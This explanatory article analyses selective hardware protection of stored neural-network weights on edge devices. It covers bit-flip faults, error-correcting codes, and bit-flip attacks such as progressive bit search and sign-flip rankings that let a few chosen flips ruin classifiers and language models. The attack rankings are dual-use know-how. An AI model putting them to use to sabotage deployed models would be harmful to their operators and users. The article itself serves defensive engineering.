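# Selective hardware protection of model weights on low-cost edge devices

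## How stored weights get corrupted and what full protection costs

Selective hardware protection means guarding only some of a neural network's stored weights against memory errors. It matters most for edge devices, such as cameras, sensors and vehicle modules, which run models locally under tight limits on memory, power and price. The usual alternative protects every stored bit equally, so it devotes the same resources to bits that hardly affect the output as to bits that can ruin it.

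A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers fixed during training, then adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights contain nearly everything the network learned. Even MobileNetV3-Large, which was designed for phones, has 5.4 million weights.

### Where a small device keeps its weights

The smallest edge devices use a microcontroller, a single chip that holds a processor and its memory. The memory consists of flash, which keeps its contents without power but is slow to write, and SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of chip area per bit and loses its contents without power. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists 512 KB to 1 MB of flash for popular parts and 128 KB of SRAM for one common model, which is why designers often cap the network at 250–500 KB. The weights usually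 sit in flash as part of the program file, while SRAM holds the intermediate results, according to *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026).

Networks too large for the chip's own memory go into external DRAM, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and must refresh that charge constantly. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Architecture Dual-Core STM32-Based Neural Interface*, built a brain-stimulation research device that can use either on-chip memory or external DRAM for weights. Its microcontroller has 2 MB of flash and 1 MB of SRAM. The processor reads a small model's weights directly from internal flash during inference (one run of the network on one input). If the model is larger, the device copies its weights from external flash into DRAM at start-up and reads them there.

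The device rarely writes the weights but reads them constantly. An ordinary network uses every weight at each inference, and an image network may apply a single weight at hundreds of positions in the picture. A flipped bit in a stored weight is therefore used in every inference until something rewrites it. A restart clears a flip in DRAM by copying the weights from flash again, but if the flip is in flash, the restart copies the error too.

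Routinely rewriting flash is an unattractive way to repair corrupted weights. *Design-Space Exploration of Distributed Neural Networks in Low-Power Wearable Nodes* (2025) puts the endurance of this kind of flash at roughly 10,000 write cycles, and on one common wearable chip each 32-bit word takes 41 microseconds to write, with the processor halted. Rewriting a 500 KB model therefore takes about five seconds, plus the time to erase the flash. Because the weights are rarely rewritten, a designer can compute their check data once, on a large computer, before the device ships.

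### What one flip does to a number

Most edge devices store quantised weights, which are small integers, often eight bits (INT8), that the device multiplies by a scale factor shared by a group of weights. The integers use two's complement, in which the leftmost of the eight bits counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number +5 is 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit changes it to 4 (00000100), while flipping its leftmost bit changes it to −128 + 5 = −123 (10000101).

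| Position of the flipped bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 becomes | 4 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 21 | 37 | 69 | −123 |

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) state in *SANAI* that a flip at position j shifts the integer by 2<sup>j</sup>, so a sign flip moves the weight by half its whole range. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight above changes from 0.05 to 0.04 if its lowest bit flips, or to −1.23 if its sign bit flips, which is close to the largest magnitude any weight in its group can have. The shifts from the eight possible flips add up to 255 steps. The sign bit accounts for 128 of them, and the top two bits together account for 192, or 75%.

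Bit flips affect floating-point numbers differently. The 32-bit format (FP32) has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is (−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e−127</sup> × 1.m, where s is the sign, e the exponent and m the fraction. A flip in the sign bit negates the weight, so 0.5 becomes −0.5. A flip in the exponent rescales it. The exponent of 0.5 is stored as 126, and flipping its lowest bit changes the weight to 1.0, while flipping its highest bit changes it to 2<sup>127</sup>, about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A flip in the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by less than one part in eight million.

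Tests on whole networks follow this arithmetic fairly closely. Lee, Lee and Lee (2026), in *FeatherGuard*, flipped one bit position at a time in FP32 weights, each bit with a probability of one in 100,000. Errors in the top exponent bit took accuracy to almost zero, and errors in the next four exponent bits also did serious damage. Flips in the sign bit, the lower exponent bits and the fraction hardly mattered. (That finding about the sign holds for sparse random flips; sign flips that someone chooses with care are far more harmful.)

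The choice of format also changes the effect of a burst of errors. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, stored image classifiers piece by piece in a 4 MB SRAM chip, hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, read the weights back and ran the damaged network on a separate computer. The pulse corrupted 6 to 7.5% of the bits in every format they tried. The accuracy of all the ResNet classifiers stored in floating point fell to about the level of guessing. In FP32, roughly 1.3% of the weights in each piece became "not a number", a special value that turns any sum that includes it into "not a number" too.

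INT8 networks did better, though not uniformly. A ResNet-50 with 75% accuracy when undamaged kept 49% when the pulse hit its last layers, but only 0.15% when it hit the first ones. The experimenters credit the bounded range of integers. Part of the benefit may come from their chip, because many corrupted bytes ended up as 254 or 255. The experimenters describe this as clamping a weight to its maximum, but in two's complement these bytes are −2 and −1, which are very mild errors. A fault that set only sign bits could damage INT8 networks much more.

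### Random causes

A radiation particle passing through a chip can deposit enough charge to change a stored bit without damaging the cell. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) describes a neutron-beam test of an embedded AMD chip running an 8-bit ResNet-50, with no error correction in the accelerator's memories. About half of 5,985 classification runs gave a wrong result without reporting an error. The beam packed a very long natural exposure into three hours, so this figure is not the failure rate in the field, and the experimenters judged the accelerator reliable for normal use.

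*Ageing and charge loss.* DRAM capacitors leak charge, and according to Lee and colleagues they leak more in heat and as manufacturers shrink them. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that permanent and intermittent faults from wear and manufacturing variation are increasingly a bigger problem in DRAM than one-off upsets, and that the newer faults often corrupt several neighbouring bits at once.

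Lowering the supply voltage saves energy but causes more memory errors. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites SRAM results in which dropping to 76% of the nominal minimum voltage cut the energy per access by 56%, with a bit error rate (the chance that a stored bit is wrong) that can exceed 10%. This is far higher than any rate that radiation causes at ground level, and a scheme that copes with one source of error may be useless against the other.

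Studies also make different assumptions about which bits random errors affect. In *AFarePart*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2025) inject faults only into the lowest four bits of 16-bit numbers, reasoning that low-order faults are more common in low-power systems. That may suit errors in arithmetic circuits. For stored weights, it looks safer to assume, as Rahaman and colleagues do, that every bit has an equal chance of error, because a memory cell that holds a sign bit is built like the cell next to it.

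### Deliberate causes

Frequent access to one row of DRAM can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip their bits. Rowhammer attacks use this effect to damage data that the attacking software has no permission to write. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) cites a 2022 study in which every recent DDR4 chip tested was vulnerable. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (Plin, Fauberteau and Nguyen, 2025) reports bit flips in the low-power DRAM of a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports them in the memory of a graphics card.

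An attacker who holds the device can disturb its power supply or clock, or aim an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at the chip. Voltage and clock disturbances tend to affect the whole system, whereas a laser affects a small chosen area, according to *SoK* (2025), a beginner's guide to such attacks. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier demonstrations against neural networks on 8-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers, on reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) and on a commercial USB accelerator. The threat to embedded hardware is thus well established, at least in the laboratory.

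Six of the seventeen earlier attacks in that list made the processor skip an instruction, so even perfect protection of the stored weights would not have stopped them. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes experiments in which a laser turned 0s into 1s while a 32-bit microcontroller was reading its flash. The faults lasted only for the read, so a background task that inspects stored weights between inferences could easily miss them. To catch them, the check has to be on the path from memory to processor.

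Rahaman and colleagues also list tampering inside the software that loads and serves a model, which has write access to the weights. This tampering requires no physical fault, and memory codes don't protect against it because the hardware computes valid check bits for whatever the software writes.

### Parity, SECDED and triple copies

The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that the number of 1s in a group is even. One flip makes the count odd, so a parity check detects the error but can't locate it. Two flips make the count even again, so the check misses them. Parity can't correct errors, which is tolerable if the device can fetch a clean copy from flash.

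An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several check bits, each storing the parity of one of several overlapping groups of bits. When a bit flips, the groups containing it fail their parity checks, and the pattern of failures gives the flip's position. To correct one flip in a codeword with k data bits, a code needs r check bits with 2<sup>r</sup> ≥ k + r + 1, because each of the k + r positions needs its own pattern, as does the case of no error. For 64 data bits, r is 7. With one more check bit, the decoder can also detect two flips but not correct them, a scheme called single-error correction, double-error detection (SECDED).

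Triple copies work by majority vote. The device stores each bit three times and takes the value that at least two copies share.

| Scheme | Extra storage | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, 1 bit per 64 | 1.6% | detects any odd number of flips |
| Parity, 1 bit per 8 | 12.5% | the same, for each byte |
| SECDED, 8 bits per 64 | 12.5% | corrects one flip per codeword, detects two |
| SECDED, 7 bits per 32 | 21.9% | the same, over a shorter codeword |
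| SECDED, 5 bits per 8 | 62.5% | the same, for each byte |
| Triple copies | 200% | corrects any bit that is wrong in one copy only |

The usual 12.5% storage overhead applies to 64-bit words, but small processors often use narrower words, for which the overhead is higher. The accelerator in *Safe-NEureka* (2026), meant for satellites, stores 39 bits for every 32 bits of data, an overhead of about 22%. It also has a memory scrubber, a circuit that periodically reads through memory and repairs single bit flips before a second flip occurs in the same codeword.

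None of these methods gives full protection. If each bit is wrong independently with probability one in a million, the chance that a 72-bit SECDED codeword contains two or more errors, too many to correct, is about 2.6 in a billion. That chance rises to 16% at a 1% error rate, and to above 99% at the 10% rate that aggressive voltage reduction can bring. Triple copies degrade more slowly, but at a 10% error rate about 2.8% of the bits they deliver are still wrong. A decoder can also add errors when a codeword has more than it can handle. Three flips may produce the same pattern as one flip elsewhere, so the circuit changes a correct bit and reports success. Clustered faults, like those Kim and colleagues describe, make such cases more likely than they would be with the independent errors assumed here.

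### Why the cost weighs more on a small device

Server budgets can cover the high cost of memory protection. Kim and colleagues report that a high-reliability server with DDR5 memory adds 25% more memory devices for system-level error correction and a further 6.25% inside each chip, about 33% in all. They also note that cost-sensitive and low-power systems often omit system-level ECC to save pins, area and power. But practice varies. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) concentrates on logic because codes usually protect storage already. LPDDR6, a recent DRAM standard for mobile devices, includes 12.5% check data. A buyer has to look up whether a given low-cost device has any ECC on its weights.

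If the chip has no built-in error correction, the cost of protection depends on the size of its memory. On a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash, SECDED adds about 62 KB to a 500 KB model, which may fit. Three copies take 1.5 MB and do not fit, so the maker must buy a larger part for every unit. On-chip SRAM is even more expensive. In a simulated edge accelerator, *Kelle* (2025) found that going from 4 MB to 8 MB of SRAM raised power by 29% and chip area by 26%. If area grows in proportion to memory, SECDED on the original 4 MB would add about 3% to the chip's area, and keeping three copies would add more than 50%.

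Error correction also adds delay and uses energy. Lee and colleagues object that every read must pass through the correction step, which hurts a device with real-time deadlines. Moving the check bits and running the encoder and decoder takes energy, and *Reducing Power Consumption of Embedded Dynamic Memories with ECCs* (2026) shows why small memories benefit less from spending it. In a DRAM-like memory, error correction can save power overall because the device can refresh its cells less often and let the code repair the few that lose their data. The saving grows with the size of the memory, while the energy used by the code depends on the number of accesses. For a frequently accessed memory, the best code corrected one error at 8 MB and three errors at 32 MB and above.

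### Can a small guarded share do most of the work?

Three easily confused quantities describe any protection scheme. *Coverage* is the share of stored weights or bits that the scheme guards. A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows whether it counts weights or bits, because a scheme that protects only the sign bit of every INT8 weight covers 100% of the weights but 12.5% of the bits. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous faults that the scheme detects or corrects. It is the relevant figure under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, and often decides whether a design reaches its required safety level, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). *Overhead* is what the protection adds in memory, chip area, energy, delay or price.

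Diagnostic coverage can be much higher or lower than coverage, the share of weight bits protected. If flips in the top two bits cause 90% of the dangerous errors in an INT8 network, and a code repairs 99% of those flips, then protecting that quarter of the bits gives a diagnostic coverage of 89%. With SECDED, the check bits add only 3.1% to the weight memory. Against an attacker who makes the processor skip instructions, the same protection has a diagnostic coverage of zero. A figure for diagnostic coverage therefore depends on which faults are considered and how likely each is assumed to be.

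The case for selective protection is that errors in some bits do much more harm than errors in others. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, call uniform SECDED unnecessarily conservative because, in 16 networks, flipping any one of the lowest 4 to 15 fraction bits, depending on the number format, reduced quality by less than 1%. Most of their faults hit intermediate results rather than stored weights, and their formats were floating point, so the numbers do not carry over directly to an INT8 model in flash. In two's complement, flipping a higher bit changes a weight more, which also suggests that harm is uneven, but a large change to a weight that the network barely uses may do no harm. Whether protecting a small share of the bits can prevent most of the harm therefore depends on how few flips it takes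 to ruin a real model, and on whether a designer can find those bits before an attacker does.

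## How few flips ruin a model and what guarding them buys

The number of flips it takes to ruin a model depends above all on whether an attacker chooses them or they happen at random. ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, or 93.5 million bits in INT8. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) reports that 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, while 13 chosen flips lowered it from 69.5% to below 0.2%, about what guessing among the 1,000 classes would give.

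Progressive bit search found the 13 flips. It uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast its error changes as each stored number changes. In each layer, the search picks the bit with the steepest gradient, tries the flip and records the error. It keeps the flip from the layer where the error rose most, then repeats the search on the damaged network. The attacker needs the weights and a few hundred sample images, but not the training data. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, took 11 flips, and the older AlexNet took 17.

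Two software remedies failed in the same tests. Storing the weights in four or six bits instead of eight made no consistent difference to the number of flips needed to ruin the model. Training a network to withstand one harmful flip at a time didn't help either, because other vulnerable bits always remained. Selective hardware protection faces the same difficulty, so it has to guard enough of the vulnerable bits that the rest no longer matter much.

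### Random flips are usually mild and occasionally ruinous

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per run in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, on 13 tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. When the flip hit a stored weight, average accuracy across the three models fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on the multiple-choice tasks and about 5 points on tasks that need a long answer. The weight stays damaged while the model writes the whole answer, so a long answer has more chances to go wrong.

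Those averages can hide a few catastrophic failures. The models used 16-bit floating point, so about one random flip in sixteen hits the top exponent bit, and Huang and colleagues found that flips in particular exponent bits cause most of the severe corruption.

INT8 has no exponent, but *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern there. In each of 500 trials, the experimenters gave every weight bit of OPT-125M, a small language model, a 3 in 10,000 chance of being flipped, which produced roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal. In 26 of them (5.2%), perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure. In some of these ruined models, the experimenters found a single bit that could cause the collapse on its own.

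How much a designer has to guard depends on whether the flips are accidental or deliberate. If accidents are the only concern, guarding the few bits that can each ruin the model may remove most of the risk, because a random flip rarely hits any other important bit. An attacker who can't reach those bits will try the next most harmful ones, so the value of protection against an attacker depends on how quickly the harm declines from one bit to the next.

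### Ten chosen sign flips

Researchers once thought the sign bit was fairly safe. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) tested floating-point image classifiers and found that exponent flips caused almost all the serious damage. The explanation was that a sign flip changes a typical weight by at most two, far less than an exponent flip can.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) showed in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* that this is a poor guide to a small number of weights. They tested 48 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured the relative accuracy reduction, (A − A<sub>k</sub>)/A, where A is a network's accuracy before the damage and A<sub>k</sub> is its accuracy after k flips. A network that falls from 80% to 40% has a relative reduction of 50%.

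Many of the 48 networks kept nearly all their accuracy after 100,000 random sign flips, but the researchers identified 16 fragile ones that lost at least half. Network size partly explains such differences, because a fixed number of flips affects a larger share of a small network's weights. The 100,000 flips hit about 0.4% of the weights in ResNet-50 and about 3% in MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones.

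Galil and colleagues then chose the flips with two quick rankings. The *size ranking* picks the largest weights in the first ten layers and needs nothing except the weights. The *one-pass ranking* also runs the network once on random noise and uses the resulting gradients. According to the paper's text, ten chosen flips cost 43 of the 48 networks more than 60% of their accuracy. (The detailed results give 42 for each ranking, a difference that hardly affects the argument.)

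| Network | Size ranking, 2 flips | Size ranking, 10 flips | One-pass ranking, 2 flips | One-pass ranking, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 81.3% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.3% | 70.6% | 22.3% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6% | 51.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.1% | 32.4% | 9.1% | 32.4% |
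| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 27.0% |

The percentages are relative reductions in accuracy, so higher means more damage. The paper's headline result is that two flips chosen by the one-pass ranking reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%, which would take a network from 80% accuracy to about 0.2%. Ten flips chosen by the size ranking reduced the same network's accuracy by only about half.

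Galil and colleagues compared small and large members of five network families and found no clear link between size and vulnerability. The comparison did not include the MobileNet, MnasNet and ShuffleNet families, which are designed for phones and similar devices. All seven networks tested from these families lost more than 99% of their accuracy after ten flips, whichever ranking was used to choose the flips. SqueezeNet 1.0, another small network, lost less, at 77.7% under the size ranking and 23.6% under the one-pass ranking. Small size alone therefore doesn't predict vulnerability, but several popular choices for edge devices are among the most fragile networks tested.

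The better results for ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B7 are only mildly reassuring, because a quick ranking can miss the most damaging bits. ResNet-18 lost 70.6% of its accuracy to ten sign flips chosen by either ranking, 88.9% to progressive bit search with up to ten flips, and 99.9% when the researchers instead flipped the top exponent bit of ten chosen weights. Damage also does not grow steadily with the number of flips, since under the one-pass ranking EfficientNet-B4 lost 99.9% of its accuracy with seven flips and 9.2% with eight.

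### Where the harmful weights are

The chosen weights are large, and negating a large weight changes it more than negating a small one. They are also in early layers, so their errors pass through the rest of the network. Position can matter more than size. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are concentrated in later layers, and flipping the signs of the five largest in the whole network removed only 0.39% of its accuracy, while a single flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9%. Selecting weights by size alone would therefore have protected the wrong ones in that network.

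*Bit-Flip Attack* contains a similar comparison for VGG-16, an image classifier trained on a ten-class task. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.6%. The pattern is less clear in ResNets, where progressive bit search spreads its flips more evenly across the layers. Galil and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why errors in early layers might grow, but they present it as motivation and rely on the experiments for support.

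Flips can also partly cancel each other. An image network's early layers contain kernels, small sets of weights that each respond to a pattern such as an edge. MobileNetV3-Large lost 81.3% of its accuracy after two sign flips in different kernels. Adding a third flip in one of those kernels reduced the loss to 47.0%, whereas adding it in a different kernel raised the loss to 94.0%. Adding up the harm of individual flips is therefore an unreliable way to estimate their combined harm.

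### Object detectors and language models

Cameras and vehicle modules often need to locate objects as well as name them. Galil and colleagues measured how well detectors do both using average precision, a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One sign flip cut the box score of Mask R-CNN, a detector built on ResNet-50, from 0.38 to 0.01. The score of YOLOv8-seg, another detector, fell from 0.33 to 0.05.

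Some of the wrong outputs still looked plausible. In one picture, a damaged Mask R-CNN outlined a dog accurately but labelled it as something else. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. A device that only checks whether its detector still produces well-formed boxes and labels would miss both errors.

The researchers tested language models on 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Undamaged, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answered 78% correctly. After two sign flips, chosen by the size ranking from its first five blocks (repeated groups of layers), it answered none correctly and repeated the same sentence about helping with the solution. A single flip chosen by the one-pass ranking removed 71.8% of its accuracy.

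This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. The two flips hit different experts. Galil and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier text, spreads the corrupted values from the text those experts process to the rest of the answer. If so, a weight can be critical even though the model uses it only occasionally.

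Two smaller models took more flips to ruin, and they were vulnerable in different places. With both rankings limited to the first five blocks, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B lost all its accuracy after 32 flips from the size ranking or 17 from the one-pass ranking. In Qwen3-4B, 30 flips from the size ranking in the first five blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3%. When that ranking covered every layer, 14 flips reduced accuracy to zero, so guarding only the early blocks would have left Qwen3-4B exposed.

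Random sign flips did much less damage. After 27 of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered 70% of the questions correctly, down from 78%. After 100, the other two models fell from 86% to 80% and from 94% to 92%. Each question is worth two percentage points, so these declines amount to between one and four questions and could be partly chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 78% to zero.

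The Qwen3-30B-A3B result shows how concentrated the harm from flips can be, but it is less useful as an example of an edge deployment. The model's weights take about 60 GB in a 16-bit format, far more than a low-cost device can hold. The classifiers and detectors are closer to what such devices run.

### What guarding the worst weights buys

A designer can use the same ranking that finds harmful weights to choose which ones to guard. Galil and colleagues marked the highest-ranked weights in each network as protected, then attacked the network with progressive bit search, allowing up to ten flips. They ran the attack three times for each number of flips. The table shows how much accuracy each network still lost.

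| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights guarded | About 1% of weights guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% (100 weights) | 0.00% (100,000 weights) |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% (250 weights) | 1.30% (250,000 weights) |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% (900 weights) | 0.21% (900,000 weights) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90% | 99.80% (30 weights) | 44.30% (30,000 weights) |

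For three of the four networks, this is strong evidence that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the vulnerability to this attack. Guarding 250 of ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights more than halved the loss, and guarding 1% nearly eliminated it. The attack came from separate work and doesn't choose its targets with the ranking used to select the guarded weights, so the result is more informative than a test that used the same ranking for both.

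The paper overstates these results. It says that guarding 1% "nullifies the attack on every model we tried", but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy. For a network that starts at about 72%, that is a drop to about 40%. It also says that guarding 0.001% halves the attack's effect on ResNet-18, but the accuracy loss fell by only a third, from 88.87% to 58.83%.

MobileNet-V2 is the most important exception here, because it is the only one of the four networks designed for phones and similar devices. Guarding 30 of its weights achieved practically nothing. The paper does not explain why. A compact network may have less redundancy, so more of its weights could do serious harm and a list of the top 1% would leave too many of them out. The experiment stops at 1%, so it doesn't show whether MobileNet-V2 would need 2%, 10% or nearly all of its weights guarded. A designer therefore can't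 assume that the ResNet-50 result holds for a smaller model.

These coverage figures count weights, so in INT8 the 1% could be as little as 0.125% of the bits, if the hardware guards only the sign bit of each selected weight. That would leave the other seven bits open to progressive bit search, which can normally flip any bit of a weight. The paper describes its defence mainly as protection for sign bits but reports results by number of parameters, and it does not make clear whether the attack was tested with only the sign bits protected or with whole weights protected.

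It is also unclear whether the search used any of its ten flips on guarded weights, where they would fail. If so, the test was easier on the defence than an attack by someone who knew which weights to skip. The 0.00% for ResNet-18 would be much stronger evidence for the defence if the search had looked for the best ten flips among the unguarded 99% of the weights.

### Does it matter which weights are guarded?

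Galil and colleagues compared their ranking with random protection to test whether the choice of weights mattered. They subjected each of the 16 fragile networks to 100,000 random sign flips while guarding 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the sign bits. Guarding the largest weights sharply reduced the damage, even at the lower shares, while guarding a random 20% barely helped.

Because the flips were random, guarding any 5% of the sign bits would block about 5,000 of the 100,000 flips. Both kinds of protection therefore stopped about the same number of flips, and the difference in damage came from which flips they stopped. This is good evidence that, in these networks, much of the harm from random sign errors comes from flips in a small set of large weights.

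The comparison is weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody repeated it with deliberately chosen flips. Random protection would probably do badly there too. If two particular flips can ruin a network, guarding a random 20% of the sign bits leaves both open 64% of the time. Even when it blocks one, the attacker may be able to use a different flip instead.

### Exponents, INT8 and the missing hardware

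The rankings and the proposed defence concentrate on sign bits, which leaves a serious gap for floating-point weights. One chosen flip in the top exponent bit reduced each of the three language models to 0% accuracy. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, even one random such flip in the first five blocks cut accuracy to 6%. When a flip in almost any weight can ruin the model, guarding a short list of critical weights offers little protection, and it makes more sense to guard the top exponent bit of every weight.

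Results for image classifiers were mixed. With ten chosen flips, EfficientNet-B0 lost 95.8% of its accuracy to sign flips and 37.4% to exponent flips. ResNet-18 lost 70.6% to sign flips and 99.9% to exponent flips. Galil and colleagues conclude that sign flips are usually more consistently destructive in vision models, but exponent flips did clearly more damage in four of the 11 networks they compared. A designer using floating point would therefore be unwise to protect only the sign bits.

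INT8 weights have no exponents, but the scale factors that groups of weights share are often floating-point numbers and need their own protection. Ranking weights by size is also much less justified, because flipping the sign bit in two's complement changes small weights as much as large ones. For example, +127 becomes −1, while 0 becomes −128, the most extreme value possible.

It is unclear from the paper how well its rankings work in INT8. The main text attributes a set of attack results to INT8 networks, but an appendix lists the same figures under full-precision networks. The table of defence results does not name a format. Anyone planning to guard an INT8 model would need to repeat both the attack and the defence on the exact integers the device stores.

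The attack also assumes that someone can change particular stored bits at will, which is hard to do with physical faults. Galil and colleagues note that Rowhammer typically causes only scattered flips, and the electromagnetic pulse in the SRAM experiment corrupted over 6% of the bits at once, without targeting particular ones. Ten freely chosen flips are therefore a severe test for a physical defence. Malicious software can change chosen bits much more easily, but error-correcting codes don't protect against ordinary writes. At least three of the six routes that the researchers list can use such writes: hidden system software, compromised firmware and peripherals with direct memory access.

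Finally, Galil and colleagues only simulated the protection. They propose keeping extra copies of the critical bits or adding an error-correcting code, but they built neither in hardware and did not measure how much memory, chip area, energy or delay either would add. Guarding 1% of the weights may take more than 1% of the resources needed to guard them all, because the guarded weights are scattered through memory among unguarded ones and the device must tell them apart on every read.

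## Ranking weights and layers by the harm they can do

The most direct way to find harmful bits is to flip each one, measure the damage on test data and restore it, but this is practical only for very small networks. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues spent more than six machine-years on about 26,000 fault tests in VGG19, an older image classifier, and two similar networks, or roughly two hours per test. VGG19 has 640 million bits in the weights of its convolution layers, which scan a picture with kernels. Testing each of those bits once at that rate would take about 150,000 machine-years. Designers therefore rank weights with a score that is quick to compute, and check the ranking on a sample of faults.

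### Estimating the harm of one sign flip

Most scores approximate the rise in the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. If one weight changes by a small amount Δ,

rise in loss ≈ gΔ + ½HΔ²

The gradient g is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and the curvature H is how fast that slope changes. Training stops where the gradients are close to zero, so the curvature term usually matters more.

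In floating point, a sign flip turns a weight θ into −θ, so Δ is −2θ and the curvature term becomes ½H(−2θ)², or 2θ²H. Galil and colleagues use this to justify ranking weights by magnitude. If H is about the same throughout a layer, the weights with the largest magnitude are the most harmful to flip. With H = 0.5, flipping a weight of 1.00 raises the loss by about 1.0, while flipping a weight of 0.05 raises it by 0.0025, 400 times less.

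In INT8, the weight equals sq, where q is the stored integer and s is the scale factor. Flipping the sign bit changes q by 128 whatever its value, so Δ is 128s or −128s. The estimate becomes ½H(128s)², or 8,192s²H, which does not include the weight itself.

| Weight | Scale factor | H | Estimated rise in loss, floating point | Estimated rise in loss, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
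| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.025 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

For an INT8 edge device, this estimate gives no reason to protect the large weights in a group before the small ones. A size ranking could still work if large weights also tend to have high curvature, but a designer would have to measure whether they do. Zeros are the worst case for a size ranking because it puts them last. Pruning sets many weights to zero to reduce computation, so a pruned network may store thousands of them.

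Weight size still matters when comparing groups. The scale factor s is usually the largest weight in the group divided by 127, so one unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for the whole group and every sign flip in it more harmful. A sensible INT8 ranking would therefore compare groups by s² times curvature, and weights within a group by curvature alone.

The same formula applies to the other bits. Each bit shifts the weight half as much as the bit above it, so its estimated harm is a quarter as large. Over the eight bits, the sign bit accounts for 75% of the total and the top two bits for 94%. If the formula didn't square the shifts, these shares would be 50% and 75%. Measurements on a small six-bit network, described below, fit the squared version better. Its sign bits caused 71% of the added error, while the predicted share was 75% with squaring and 51% without.

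All these estimates assume small changes, but a flip can move a weight by half its range. They are therefore better at ranking weights than at predicting how much accuracy a flip will remove. They also treat each flip separately. Flipping the signs of two floating-point weights, i and j, adds the term 4θ<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>H<sub>ij</sub>, where H<sub>ij</sub> measures how changing one weight alters the slope for the other, and this term can be negative. Galil and colleagues explain partial cancellation within a kernel by this kind of interaction. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and edge-detecting kernels contain weights of opposite sign, so the errors from two flips can offset each other.

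### How each method works

| Method | What it needs | Score | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | the weights | absolute value of θ | one pass through the list of weights |
| Gradient times weight | the weights and labelled examples | (gθ)² | one forward and one backward run per example |
| Curvature | the weights and labelled examples | an approximation to H, or to H times θ | repeated backward runs |
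| Faults in one layer | a network that runs and a test set | average accuracy lost | layers × trials × test examples |
| Progressive bit search | a network that runs and sample examples | rise in loss after a trial flip | for each flip, one backward run and one trial per layer |

Besides the INT8 problem, ranking weights by size ignores which layer a weight is in, so it failed on ShuffleNetV2 until the researchers restricted it to early layers.

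The Taylor score ranks weights by gradient times weight. Software runs labelled examples through the network, works backwards to find the gradient g for every weight θ, multiplies the two and squares the result. Training pushes g towards zero, but gradients on individual examples remain, and their squares are a common stand-in for curvature, which Galil and colleagues also use. If g² approximates H, then (gθ)² approximates θ²H, which is half the floating-point estimate above. The score fails if the software averages the gradients before squaring them, because gradients with opposite signs then cancel out. By the same reasoning, an INT8 version should multiply the gradient by the scale factor instead of the weight.

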